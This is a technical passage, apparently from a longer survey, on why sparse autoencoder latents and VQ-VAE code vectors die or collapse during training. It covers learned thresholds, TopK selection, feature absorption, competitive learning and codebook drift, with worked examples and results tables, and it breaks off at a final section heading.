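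### When thresholds adapt too slowly

It can be hard to know in advance how many active latents a given $\lambda$ will produce. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tried a penalty that sets a target for the total:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\lVert z\rVert_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2.$$

This pushes thresholds up when too many latents are active and down when too few are. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the trained SAEs ended close to their targets.

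The thresholds don't always adjust fast enough to keep the number of active latents at its target. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the same penalty, with a target of 256 active latents, in SAEs that add random noise to the pre-activations before applying the threshold. At the two highest noise levels, the SAEs used only 122 and 203 latents, because the noise pushed pre-activations below the thresholds faster than the penalty could lower the thresholds. At another noise level, the number was 30% above the target. Ordinary SAEs don't have this added noise, so these figures don't indicate how large the errors would normally be.

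Missing the target sparsity also makes SAEs harder to compare. Across the noise levels in that study, SAEs with more active latents tended to reconstruct better, so a difference in reconstruction accuracy could come from sparsity rather than feature quality.

### One threshold for every latent

BatchTopK doesn't have this lag during training, because each batch in effect sets a new cutoff that keeps exactly the target number of values. This controls only the total, so individual latents can still die, and Bussmann and colleagues include an auxiliary loss to counter this. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the per-batch selection. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls the two equivalent, but they match only approximately on any given batch.

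In the toy SAE from the first section, BatchTopK kept the values 3, 2, 1.9 and 0.9 for the inputs $(3, 0.5, 2)$ and $(0.2, 0.1, 0.9)$. If the smallest value kept in another batch is 1.5, the estimated threshold is the average of 0.9 and 1.5, or 1.2. The second input then has no active latents, although it had one during training.

A single threshold also can't suit latents with different ranges of scores. Suppose one latent scores 1 when its feature is present and 0.1 when it isn't, while another scores 10 and 2. The first latent needs a threshold between 0.1 and 1, and the second needs one between 2 and 10. A threshold of 1.5 would leave the first latent always inactive and the second always active.

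*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes this as a threshold that is too high and too low at the same time. Training can't correct it directly, because BatchTopK's threshold has no gradient. In that study, JumpReLU SAEs seemed to perform better than BatchTopK SAEs when many latents were active. Their thresholds also varied more across latents as the number of active latents rose, which fits the idea that separate thresholds help.

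The average thresholds are harder to interpret. BatchTopK's threshold fell as more latents were active, as expected, while JumpReLU's rose. But the encoder biases also rose, and a latent with bias $b$ is active when $w \cdot x > \theta - b$, so a higher threshold may just offset a higher bias.

### Starting at a chosen usage frequency

Another option is to use a sample of inputs to set each latent's bias once, before training, so that its score is above zero on a target fraction of inputs. This can activate a latent that a large mean activation would otherwise leave dead. If the mean shifts a latent's score by −10 and the rest of the score is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a bias of 6.9 makes the latent active on 0.1% of inputs. This avoids waiting for $b_{\text{pre}}$ to learn the mean, which can be very slow.

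Starting at that frequency doesn't keep the latent there, though. If the mean activation has a length of 1,000, changing the encoder vector by only 0.001 along the mean shifts every score by 1. In this example, that would raise the latent's frequency from 0.1% to 1.8% or lower it to 0.002%. Subtracting the mean from the activations removes this sensitivity, but setting the bias does not.

### A collapse on SmolLM3-3B

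The clearest case of trouble with learned thresholds comes from a variant of the gated SAE. Like JumpReLU, the gated SAE of *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) separates activating a latent from calculating its value, and it uses a gate to switch the latent on.

Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) extended this design in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* so that a latent can be positive or negative. Each latent has two thresholds for its gate score. The latent is positive when the score is above the upper threshold, negative when it is below the lower one, and zero in between. They trained these SAEs at three sites in each of two small language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B.

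Training failed at one of the six sites, the output of a middle layer of SmolLM3-3B. With 32,768 latents and about 64 active per input, the SAEs explained essentially none of the variance, while every other type of SAE explained at least 99%. The worst run had an $R^2$ of −4.3, which is far worse than always predicting the mean. SAEs of the same type with 16,384 latents did not have this problem.

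The smaller SAEs also started with thresholds of 0.001 instead of 0.5, and whenever resampling gave a dead latent new weights, it reset that latent's thresholds to their starting values. To find the cause, the researchers examined the training records of every run they had kept from this site, including abandoned pilots, and trained 12 new SAEs.

A run counted as collapsed if its final $R^2$ was below 0.5, or if its reconstruction loss was more than ten times its earlier level for over 10% of the remaining steps. A run counted as degraded if its loss was more than three times that level for over 25% of the remaining steps. The table shows the total number of collapsed and degraded runs.

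| Latents | Thresholds reset with resampling | Collapsed | Degraded | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | no | 64 | 0 | 20 |
| 16,384 | no | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 32,768 | yes | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 16,384 | yes | 0 | 0 | 56 |

Training became unstable earlier when the thresholds unfroze earlier, which is strong evidence that learning the thresholds set off the instability. The original large SAEs kept their thresholds frozen for the first 80,000 of 450,000 steps, and the median collapse began eight steps after they unfroze. In the 12 new runs, the researchers froze the thresholds for 0, 40,000 or 80,000 steps, and all 12 collapsed. The six runs with an 80,000-step freeze became unstable within four steps of its end. Those with a 40,000-step freeze were already unstable by about step 45,000, when the check for instability began. However, some of the smaller SAEs without resets became unstable much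 later, up to 130,000 steps after unfreezing.

### Did resetting the thresholds prevent it?

The best comparison of runs with and without resets comes from SAEs with 16,384 latents, starting thresholds of 0.001 and an 80,000-step freeze. Of the 16 runs without resets, 12 collapsed or degraded, while all 24 runs with resets were stable.

The evidence is weaker for the larger SAEs. All 16 of their runs with resets were pilots, and the records stop after 200,000 or 225,000 steps, at most half the full length. Four had degraded by then, but whether they would have collapsed is unknown. The 12 new runs all had resets turned off, so they tested the cause of the collapse but not the remedy.

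Wieciech and colleagues suggest that the instability arises from dead latents. If a latent is resampled with new weights but keeps the thresholds that suited its old ones, it may stay dead or suddenly switch on with a large value.

This doesn't fully explain the timing. Resampling happened every 12,500 steps, so the last one before the thresholds unfroze would have been at step 75,000 and the next at step 87,500. Resetting a frozen threshold to its starting value changes nothing, so the first reset that could have had an effect came about 7,500 steps after unfreezing. Many of the collapses began within ten steps of unfreezing. Resets might help a run recover, but it is unclear how they could prevent the initial jump in the loss, unless the setting also changed something else.

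The other five sites were stable without resets. The researchers attribute the difference to the unusually wide range of activation values at this site, but didn't test that explanation. These SAEs also train their thresholds through a separate auxiliary loss, so the result may not carry over to JumpReLU. On Pythia-1B, removing that loss left 98% of latents dead and only about two active per input, regardless of the sparsity penalty.

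The results also conflict on where thresholds should start. Without resets, collapse on SmolLM3-3B was generally more common when thresholds started higher, and the researchers recommend starting them low and using resets. But at another site, in Pythia-1B, starting them at 0.001 left 27% of latents dead, compared with 0.8% at 0.1.

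## What does choosing the top k do to the features?

A TopK SAE needs no learned thresholds, because it activates the $k$ latents that score highest on each input. But it considers each score separately, so two latents that detect nearly the same thing are often both chosen, keeping out a third that would have improved the reconstruction more. When $k$ is smaller than the number of features in the input, the SAE can also reduce its error by merging features that often occur together, so even perfect training gives the wrong dictionary. Choosing winners one at a time, as a competitive network did in 1990, helps with duplicates, but merging features can still reduce the error.

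### Two winners for one feature

Suppose an SAE has $k = 2$, no biases and three latents. Each latent uses its own unit vector for both encoding and decoding. The vectors for latents A and B are nearly the same, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.96, 0.28)$, and the vector for latent C is $(0, 1)$. On the input $(3, 2)$, A, B and C score 3, 3.44 and 2.

| How the SAE chooses | Winners | Reconstruction | Squared error |
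|---|---|---|---|
| Two highest scores at once | B and A | (6.30, 0.96) | 12.0 |
| One at a time, subtracting each winner's part | B, then C | (3.30, 2.00) | 0.09 |
| Best possible pair | A and C | (3, 2) | 0 |

TopK chooses A and B, which both reconstruct the first number, so their sum is about twice that number. The error is almost as large as the 13 that the SAE would get by reconstructing nothing.

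A and B share this error, and the gradient lowers both scores. If training repeats this input and changes only the encoder vectors, A drops below 2 first and C takes its place. A and B compete for one place even though the SAE has two. If this happens on most inputs, A ends up rarely active or dead, though which of the two this happens to can depend on the seed. In ordinary competitive learning, two similar units divide the nearby inputs between them and both keep learning.

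### Choosing winners one at a time

Mozer wanted several winners per input and first considered independent pools of units, with one winner in each. This often fails because every pool finds the same grouping if that grouping is clearly the best. In iterative competitive learning, each pool instead receives only what the earlier pools missed:

$$x^{(s+1)} = x^{(s)} - w^{(s)}_{\text{winner}}.$$

Mozer's example uses the four corners of the rectangle from the first section, where k-means had two possible results. The first pool places its two units at $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$. Subtracting the winning unit's position from a corner leaves either $(0, -0.5)$ or $(0, 0.5)$, and the second pool learns to tell these apart. Two pools of two units can then identify all four corners.

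An early pool learns the same thing no matter how many pools follow it. After training 80 pools on patches of an image, Mozer could compress the image with only the first 32, without retraining. To prevent dead units, Mozer added a term that favored units winning equally often, but its weight fell to zero after 5,000 of the 125,000 training trials. The method turned out to be essentially the same as multistep vector quantization, an existing compression technique.

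Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, describe a modern SAE that works in a similar way. Their matching-pursuit SAE has a single dictionary rather than separate pools, and each winner's value can vary. At every step, the SAE finds the decoder vector $d_i$ with the largest dot product with the residual $r$ and subtracts that latent's part:

$$r \leftarrow r - (d_i \cdot r)\,d_i.$$

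Each step lowers the squared error by $(d_i \cdot r)^2$, so an extra step can never make the reconstruction worse. Users can therefore change $k$ after training, whereas a TopK SAE can get worse if they raise $k$ above its training value, because its decoder has adapted to sums of exactly that many latents. However, the stepwise method has to run its $k$ steps in sequence.

On four image models, matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations better than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. Another test used artificial data with 20 concepts, some of which were subtypes of others. When concepts at the same level overlapped only slightly, the matching-pursuit SAE was the only one to recover both the levels and the relations within them.

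*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used much harder artificial data, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated or form hierarchies, and the most common is hundreds of times more frequent than the rarest. The matching-pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but recovered the true features poorly. Packing the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, made these SAEs explain more variance and recover the features less well, while the other SAEs explained less variance. A step-by-step encoder can apparently use chance overlaps to reduce its error without learning the true features.

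This test is more relevant to language models because it has about 800 times as many features. The matching-pursuit SAEs also had no dead latents in any setting, so the absence of dead latents is not good evidence that an SAE has learned the correct dictionary.

### Pushing the runner-up away

Another old answer to duplicate winners is to separate them by force. Xu, Krzyzak and Oja (1993), in *Rival penalized competitive learning for clustering analysis, RBF net, and curve detection*, started from frequency-sensitive competitive learning, which multiplies each unit's distance by its number of wins. They found that it did significantly worse when the network had the wrong number of units. Their remedy moves the winner $c$ toward the input and the runner-up $r$ away from it, at a much lower rate:

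$$\Delta w_c = \alpha_c\,(x - w_c), \qquad \Delta w_r = -\alpha_r\,(x - w_r).$$

Suppose all inputs are at 0 and two units start at 1 and 2. The closer unit wins and moves toward each input at a rate of 0.1, while its rival moves away at a rate of 0.01. If we ignore the win counts, the first input moves the units to 0.9 and 2.02. After 100 inputs, the winner is almost exactly at 0 and the rival is at 5.4. The method is designed to make surplus units dead, and the number of units left near the data is its estimate of the number of clusters.

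*A Cost-Function Approach to Rival Penalized Competitive Learning (RPCL)* (Ma and Wang, 2006) analyzes a version in which the push depends on distance. It proves that at a local minimum of the cost function, some units stay within a sphere around the data while the others move off to infinity. If the minimum is global, the number of units that stay equals the true number of clusters. Training may stop at a local minimum that isn't global, so the count can be wrong.

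SAE researchers usually treat dead latents as a failure, but an SAE with more latents than there are features should have some. *Broken Latents*, a post about SAEs on toy data, reports an example with eight latents and four independent features. In an ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty, only two of the four surplus latents died. Of the other two, one duplicated an existing latent and one represented a combination of two features. With tied weights, all four surplus latents died and the other four matched the true features.

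Penalizing the runner-up would be risky in an SAE because the second-highest latent often represents another feature that is present. In *Plasticity-Mediated Competitive Learning*, Schraudolph and Sejnowski show how forcing units apart can fail. Their data form three long parallel clusters, and two units have to find the two gaps between them. A rule that decorrelated the units made them nearly perpendicular, so they couldn't separate the clusters. They concluded that features need to be distinct but not uncorrelated.

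### Do overlapping features cause dead latents?

Chaudhry and colleagues tested TopK on overlapping features. Their artificial data has 1,024 features in 256 dimensions, and every feature has a component along the same direction. The coherence $\rho$ sets the size of that component and is roughly the cosine similarity between two features. The table compares TopK with their own method on the artificial data at $\rho = 0.9$ and on Pythia-70M, a small language model.

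| Data | Active latents (approx.) | Dead, TopK | Dead, new method | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 47% | 51% |
| Artificial | 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 55% | 67% |
| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68% | 63% |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76% | 72% |
| Pythia-70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 90% | 85% |

None of the SAEs used an auxiliary loss or resampling, so the comparison between the two methods is fair, but we can't tell from it whether the new method would beat TopK as people normally train it. On Pythia-70M, TopK reconstructed better than the new method throughout and had fewer dead latents at the smallest $k$. On the artificial data, the large mean could instead explain TopK's dead latents.

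The new method replaces TopK with a ReLU and two penalties:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_i m_i\, z_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i z_i^2.$$

The multiplier $m_i$ depends on the latent's recent average activation. In the runs on Llama 3.1 8B, it was the square root of the ratio of the average among the most active 5% of latents to the latent's own average, kept between 0.01 and 10. A latent as active as that top group has a multiplier of 1, and one with a hundredth of that activity has a multiplier of 10. This is the reverse of a conscience, since it penalizes activity more in latents that are rarely active. One passage in the paper attributes its results to a larger penalty on highly active latents, which contradicts the paper's own formula.

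The squared penalty is a more likely reason that fewer latents died. If two identical latents share a value of 2 equally, their squared penalty is 2, but it would be 4 if one latent carried it all, so the loss is lower when both stay active. On the artificial data, using the multipliers without the squared penalty usually led to a collapse, with fewer than two active latents per input. The ReLU probably helps too, because a latent only has to score above zero to be active.

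Some of the remaining 41% may also be due to the mean. According to Simon and colleagues' formula, about a third of the latents would start below zero on every input in data like these.

TopK SAEs kept some duplicates despite the competition. The two most similar decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.99 on Pythia-70M and 1.00 on Llama. Latents can share a decoder direction and still survive if their encoders respond to different inputs.

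### When k is too small

Suppose two features, at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, each occur alone in 30% of inputs and occur together in the other 40%. An SAE with $k = 1$ and the correct dictionary reconstructs inputs that contain one feature exactly but misses one feature whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.4.

Now tilt each vector toward the other by an angle $\theta$. With tied weights, the average error becomes

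$$0.6\,\sin^2\theta + 0.4\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

For a small tilt, the error on single features rises in proportion to $\theta^2$, while the error on pairs falls in proportion to $\theta$. A small tilt therefore lowers the total error, so the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum. The best equal tilt is about 27 degrees, which gives the vectors $(0.89, 0.45)$ and $(0.45, 0.89)$ and halves the error to 0.2. Each latent then represents a mixture of the two features. With $k = 2$, the correct dictionary has no error, so tilting no longer helps.

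*Sparse but Wrong* tests this on larger toy problems. One had 50 correlated features, with 11 active on average. An SAE limited to 5 active latents reached a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary reached 4.88 under the same limit. In another test, with five features and two active on average, an SAE that started from the correct dictionary moved away from it when limited to 1.8 active latents. Latents also took on negative components of features that rarely occurred with their own. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might therefore include a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

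These results add to the case against judging SAEs by their error at a given sparsity, because anyone using that test would reject a perfect dictionary when $k$ is too low.

A low $k$ can also leave latents almost unused. On *SynthSAEBench*, where about 34 features are active per input, more latents were dead when SAEs used 15 active latents per input than when they used more, even with an auxiliary loss. This affected BatchTopK SAEs and especially Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first part of the dictionary also has to reconstruct the input alone. The researchers counted a latent as dead if it didn't activate on a million inputs, but these latents did still activate very occasionally. They can't have been representing rare features, because even the rarest feature should appear about 500 times in a million inputs. The researchers suspect that the SAEs were stuck in poor local minima.

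### Feature absorption

Choosing the top k especially favors merging when one feature always comes with another. Suppose "animal" is at $(1, 0)$ and "dog" adds $(0, 1)$, so every dog gives the input $(1, 1)$. With $k = 1$, separate latents for the two features leave a squared error of 1 on every dog. If the second latent points along $(1, 1)$ instead, the error is zero on both dogs and other animals. The first latent then appears to detect animals but doesn't activate on dogs. This is called feature absorption because the dog latent has absorbed part of the animal feature.

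A larger $k$ removes the need for absorption here. But an L1 penalty can cause absorption even without a limit on the number of active latents, because a merged latent needs a smaller total activation than two separate ones.

*Broken Latents* describes this outcome in an SAE with four latents for four features. The parent latent's encoder learned to exclude inputs with the child feature, and the child latent's decoder learned the sum of both features. Tied weights prevented this, because a latent then can't detect one thing and reconstruct another. But tied weights did not prevent mixing when the SAE had 5 latents for 20 features. Even an SAE with a single latent mixed the parent feature with its children. Tied SAEs on Gemma 2 2B showed similar problems, which makes sense if a language model has more features than any SAE has latents.

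### When k is too large

When $k$ is too large, reconstruction error may not be enough to identify the right dictionary. Suppose the features $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ never occur together but $k$ is 2. Decoder vectors along $(2, -1)$ and $(-1, 2)$ can reconstruct both inputs exactly, with positive values, so their reconstruction error is no higher than that of the true features. In the 50-feature test of *Sparse but Wrong*, an SAE with 18 active latents instead of 11 mixed some features but still learned many correct latents, whereas with 5 every latent was affected.

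Mixed latents overlap more, so the paper proposes choosing $k$ where the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder vectors is lowest. On the toy data this gave the correct value of 11. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity rose sharply when $k$ fell below about 200, and the SAEs were best at detecting known concepts near that value. Many public SAEs use a $k$ below 100. On one Gemma layer the similarity hardly changed over a wide range of $k$, so it is better for ruling out values that are too low than for finding an exact one.

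It isn't clear that a language model has one correct $k$. Chaudhry and colleagues treat sparsity as a choice that balances interpretability against accuracy. The best $k$ also seems to depend on dictionary size. On *SynthSAEBench*, 25 active latents worked well for most SAEs even though about 34 features were active, probably because the SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as the data had features.

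### Starting with a large k

*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced the TopK rule with tied weights and already reported trouble with small $k$. On handwritten digits with $k = 15$, the network began by assigning individual units to groups of images, much as k-means does. Those units kept winning, and the others died. Makhzani and Frey therefore started with $k = 100$, which gave every unit a good chance of winning early on. They lowered $k$ steadily to 15 over the first half of training and kept it there for the second half.

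They also proved a condition under which the $k$ highest scores identify the right units. If the largest and smallest true values are $z_1$ and $z_k$, and no two dictionary vectors have an absolute cosine similarity above $\mu$, it is enough that

$$k\,\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2 z_1}.$$

With equal values and $k = 32$, the theorem's condition limits $\mu$ to at most 0.016. The near-duplicates in Chaudhry and colleagues' SAEs far exceed this limit. The selection can still be right when the condition fails, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

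Starting with a large $k$ also helps an SAE learn the correct features, as *Sparse but Wrong* shows on the 50-feature data. The researchers moved the number of active latents to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 training steps, then kept it there for the last 5,000. SAEs that started at 20 learned the correct features, but those that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end. This fits the two-feature example, in which too small a $k$ rewards mixing. It also suggests that lowering $k$ is much safer than raising it, as long as the final value isn't too low.

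### Letting k vary by input

A fixed $k$ is bound to be wrong for some inputs if the number of features varies between them. BatchTopK lets $k$ vary between inputs and sets only its average, but this doesn't help when the average is too low. Most of the toy experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* used BatchTopK, and features still merged in that case.

Another approach is to keep adding latents until they account for the input's length. *Sparse but Wrong* describes an SAE of this kind, which assumes that the true features are as close to perpendicular as possible. If they were exactly perpendicular, their squared values would add up to the input's squared length. In the toy SAE from the first section, the input $(3, 0.5, 2)$ has a squared length of 13.25. Its strongest latent accounts for 9 of this and its two strongest for 13. For $(0.2, 0.1, 0.9)$, the strongest latent alone accounts for 0.81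 of 0.86. A rule that stops at 90% would therefore use two latents for the first input and one for the second. Outside this toy example, this type of SAE seems to activate far more latents than researchers usually consider practical.

JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary and adds a fixed penalty to the loss for each one. On the 50-feature data, a wide range of penalties gave close to the correct 11 active latents, so the researcher didn't need to know the number in advance. On *SynthSAEBench*, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs recovered features about equally well, but there a controller adjusted JumpReLU's penalty to reach a preset number of active latents, which removed any advantage it might have had in finding the number by itself.

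## What happens when the inputs shift during training?

All the failures described so far can happen when the inputs stay the same throughout training. If the inputs shift, a unit can also die because the data move away from it while it isn't learning. According to two papers from 2026, this is why VQ-VAEs have unused code vectors, since the network that supplies their inputs is still learning. An SAE's inputs come from a model that is no longer training, so they don't shift, but the part of the input that each latent needs to reconstruct still changes as the other latents learn.

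### Inputs that keep switching units

Competitive learning can fail to settle even on a fixed set of inputs. Grossberg (1976), in *Adaptive pattern classification and universal recoding*, proved that it reaches a stable classification if the inputs are sparse enough or there are enough units. Otherwise, an input can keep switching between units.

Suppose units A and B start at 2 and 8 on a line, the learning rate is 0.5, and the inputs 0, 7, 5, 3, 10 and 5 repeat in that order. The first round goes as follows.

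| Input | Winner | A afterwards | B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 | 8 |
| 7 | B | 1 | 7.5 |
| 5 | B | 1 | 6.25 |
| 3 | A | 2 | 6.25 |
| 10 | B | 2 | 8.13 |
| 5 | A | 3.5 | 8.13 |

Every later round has the same winners, so the input 5 switches units twice per round forever. This switching depends on the order of the inputs and on the learning rate. If the same inputs arrive as 0, 3, 7, 5, 5, 10, B wins both 5s in every round. B also wins them in the original order if the learning rate is 0.1. *Competitive Networks*, a set of textbook slides, gives a similar example with two units and eight inputs, and likewise attributes the switching to large learning rates and inputs without clear clusters.

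According to *Competitive Learning* (Grossberg, 1987), this instability affects all the models in Rumelhart and Zipser's 1985 paper. Lowering the learning rate often helps, but the network must then see each pattern very many times, according to *Neural Network Models for Pattern Recognition and Associative Memory* (Carpenter, 1991). Slow learning also can't prevent gradual drift. If the inputs rise from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, a unit with a learning rate of 0.5 is never more than 0.2 from the current input, but by the end it no longer represents 0. Stopping learning prevents this drift, but then the network can't learn anything new.

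### The vigilance test

Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, call this the stability–plasticity dilemma: a network has to learn new patterns without erasing the ones it already knows. Their solution is to check how well the winner fits the input before letting it learn:

1. The network finds the unit that responds most strongly to the input, as in competitive learning.
2. It compares the input with that unit's template, the pattern the unit has learned.
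3. If the template covers enough of the input, the unit learns from it. The vigilance parameter sets how much is enough.
4. Otherwise, the network switches that unit off until the input ends, and tries the next one.
5. If no trained unit passes the test, an unused unit learns the input.

Suppose the template must cover 80% of the input's features. If the template lacks one of the input's features, an input with three features fails (67% covered), but an input with 31 passes (97%). In the example on the line, we could require the winner to be within 2 of the input. The first input at 5 would then be too far from both A and B, so a third unit would learn it.

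With binary inputs, a template keeps only the features it shares with the inputs it accepts. It can lose features but not regain them, so a template with 31 features can change at most 31 times. Carpenter and Grossberg report that learning stabilizes for any list of binary inputs in any order.

The drawback is that the network needs unused units, and the number it uses depends on the vigilance setting. High vigilance produces many narrow categories, and noisy inputs can use up units quickly. The final categories can still depend on the order of the inputs, so two runs can learn different categories even if both are stable.

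### How a codebook collapses

In a VQ-VAE, the inputs to the codebook really do move. Van den Oord and colleagues introduced this design in 2017, and image generators now commonly use it to turn pictures into lists of discrete codes. An encoder turns an image $x$ into vectors $z$, the codebook replaces each $z$ with its nearest code vector $c$, and a decoder rebuilds the image as $\hat x$. For one vector, the loss is

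$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lVert \text{sg}[z] - c \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert z - \text{sg}[c] \rVert^2,$$

where sg means that training treats the term in brackets as a constant. The second term moves the code vector toward the encoder's output, and the third moves the output toward the code vector.

Large codebooks often collapse, meaning that most code vectors go unused. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, explain this as follows:

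1. Each encoder output in a batch selects its nearest code vector.
2. The training step moves the selected code vectors toward those outputs. The rest of the codebook stays still.
3. The same step changes the encoder's weights, which moves its outputs for all images, including those outside the batch.
4. Some of these outputs are now closer to a different code vector. A code vector that loses all its outputs stops learning.
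5. The encoder keeps moving, so the dead code vector can fall further behind.

For example, suppose the encoder's outputs form two groups, at 0 and 4, with a code vector on each. If the encoder adds 3 to every output before either code vector moves, the groups are at 3 and 7. The code vector at 4 is now nearest to both, and the one at 0 is dead. If the outputs had shifted by 1 at a time and both code vectors had caught up after each step, both would have survived.

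Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *NSVQ*, argue that collapse can also feed on itself. Choosing the nearest code vector has no useful gradient, so training passes the decoder's gradient to the encoder as if $c$ and $z$ were the same. The resulting error in the encoder's gradient is approximately

$$J^\top H\,(c - z),$$

where $J$ describes how the encoder's output depends on its weights, and $H$ is the curvature of the decoder's loss. Dead code vectors leave larger gaps between $c$ and $z$. This makes the gradient less accurate, which can move the encoder further and leave more code vectors behind.

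### Is drift really the cause?

The clearest evidence comes from a stress test in *NSVQ*, which multiplied the encoder's learning rate by factors from 0.1 to 10 and kept the other settings fixed. With no protection for the codebook, a faster encoder drifted more, its outputs switched code vectors more often, and the codebook collapsed. With protection, drift and switching still increased, but codebook use and image quality hardly changed. The test supports the idea that code vectors die when they can't keep up with the encoder. It is weaker evidence for the feedback loop because *NSVQ* didn't measure the error in the gradient.

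A second experiment makes bad starting positions an unlikely explanation. The researchers trained an autoencoder without a codebook, then used k-means to place code vectors among its outputs. Codebook use still fell when training resumed with the codebook.

*Beyond Stationarity* also predicts that larger batches should help, because each step then updates more code vectors. In a VQ-VAE with 64 code vectors, larger batches did consistently improve the reconstructed images. However, the researchers didn't measure codebook use in this test, and larger batches also make gradients less noisy, which could also explain the improvement.

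The paper's own results suggest that collapse depends on more than drift, which the paper calls its fundamental cause. A codebook updated by moving averages also moves only the selected code vectors, yet in the paper's tests on photos of faces it kept all 8,912 in use despite the drift. In the ImageNet tests of *NSVQ*, the same kind of codebook used only 4.5% of its 65,536 code vectors.

### Helping the codebook keep up

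Both papers also move code vectors that weren't selected. In *Beyond Stationarity*, a method called NS-VQ moves each of them toward the encoder's output $z$ by an amount proportional to

$$e^{-\lVert z - c_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}\,(z - c_j).$$

The width $2\sigma^2$ starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% after each pass through the data, much as sharing shrinks in neural gas. But a code vector far from the data hardly moves, unlike one in neural gas.

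The paper's other method, TransVQ, keeps the original codebook fixed and passes it through a small trainable network. Any change to that network moves all the code vectors, including those that weren't selected. SimVQ, an older method, does this with a single linear map. With 8,912 code vectors of 64 numbers each, all three methods used the whole codebook.

NSVQ uses an update like NS-VQ's and adds two steps. It replaces unused code vectors with slightly altered copies of used ones, and it freezes the encoder late in training. The table shows how adding each step changed rFID on ImageNet with 65,536 code vectors. rFID measures how much the reconstructed images differ statistically from the originals, so lower is better.

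| Training | Code vectors used | rFID |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.4% | 3.74 |
| Nearby losers also move | 99.1% | 2.58 |
| The same, with replacement | 100% | 2.24 |
| The same, with the encoder frozen late | 100% | 2.10 |
| SimVQ, for comparison | 100% | 2.39 |

Moving nearby losers accounts for most of the improvement. Freezing the encoder helps the codebook settle, but many code vectors still go unused. On photos of faces, freezing alone left only 36% of the code vectors in use, compared with 82% for replacement alone and 84% for moving nearby losers alone.

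High codebook use doesn't guarantee good reconstructions. In one test in *Beyond Stationarity*, the moving-average codebook used all 64 of its code vectors but had an rFID of 159 (lower is better), while SimVQ and the two new methods scored about 23.

### Random restarts and soft updates

The older remedy is to restart rarely used code vectors by replacing them with recent encoder outputs, as Jukebox, a music generator from 2020, and SoundStream, an audio compressor from 2021, did. This resembles resampling in SAEs, and it suits an encoder that is still changing because the new vectors start near the encoder's current outputs.

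*K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* compares restarts with soft updates, in which several code vectors learn from each encoder output. The researchers trained small VQ-VAEs with 512 code vectors on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Each encoder output always used the nearest code vector, so the runs differed only in how the codebook learned. Restarts happened every 100 steps and moved each code vector that averaged less than one selection per step to a random encoder output.

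| Code vectors that learn | Update | Used, out of 512 | Squared error (× 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner only | Gradient | 372 | 4.16 |
| Winner only | Moving average | 104 | 4.98 |
| Winner only, with restarts | Gradient | 512 | 3.96 |
| Winner only, with restarts | Moving average | 512 | 3.98 |
| All, weighted by distance | Gradient | 511 | 3.93 |
| All, weighted by distance | Moving average | 504 | 4.06 |
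| Only those close enough | Gradient | 455 | 3.99 |
| Only those close enough | Moving average | 211 | 4.49 |

Letting all the code vectors learn worked about as well as restarts. The errors of those four versions were within one standard deviation of each other over three seeds. The versions in the last two rows give no weight to code vectors beyond a certain distance, and they left more code vectors unused, which helps explain why soft updates work.

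Even in the version where all code vectors learn, their weights fall quickly with distance from the encoder output. For a typical output, a code vector at twice the winner's squared distance gets about 0.7% of the winner's weight. The codebook started at random encoder outputs, so few code vectors were far from the data at first. Soft updates might help less if more of them started far away.

### What moves in a sparse autoencoder

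*Beyond Stationarity* raises the question of why researchers don't just train an ordinary autoencoder, freeze it, and run k-means on its outputs. Training an SAE on a finished model is similar. The SAE's inputs don't drift, but the model can't adjust its activations to suit the dictionary the way a VQ-VAE's encoder can.

What a latent has to explain can still move. For latent $i$, it is the part of the input that the other latents leave over:

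$$r_i = x - b_{\text{pre}} - \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\, d_j.$$

A latent that is inactive for a long time can become redundant even if its own weights don't change, because the other latents keep training. Suppose the input is $(3, 2)$, $b_{\text{pre}}$ is zero, and the only active latent reconstructs $(3, 0)$. A dead latent with the decoder vector $(0, 1)$ could supply the missing $(0, 2)$. If the active latent's decoder vector then turns to point along $(3, 2)$, that latent can reconstruct the whole input alone, and the dead latent has nothing to add.

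The SAE's encoder also changes during training, but differently from a VQ-VAE's. Updating one latent's encoder vector doesn't change the other latents' scores, and only $b_{\text{pre}}$ shifts all the scores together. In a TopK SAE, a latent can still drop out of the top $k$ because other latents' scores have risen.

The feedback loop that *NSVQ* proposes shouldn't occur in ReLU and TopK SAEs. It depends on the error introduced by treating a code vector and an encoder output as the same thing when computing gradients, which these SAEs don't do. JumpReLU SAEs use an approximate gradient, but only for their thresholds.

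### Which remedies should transfer?

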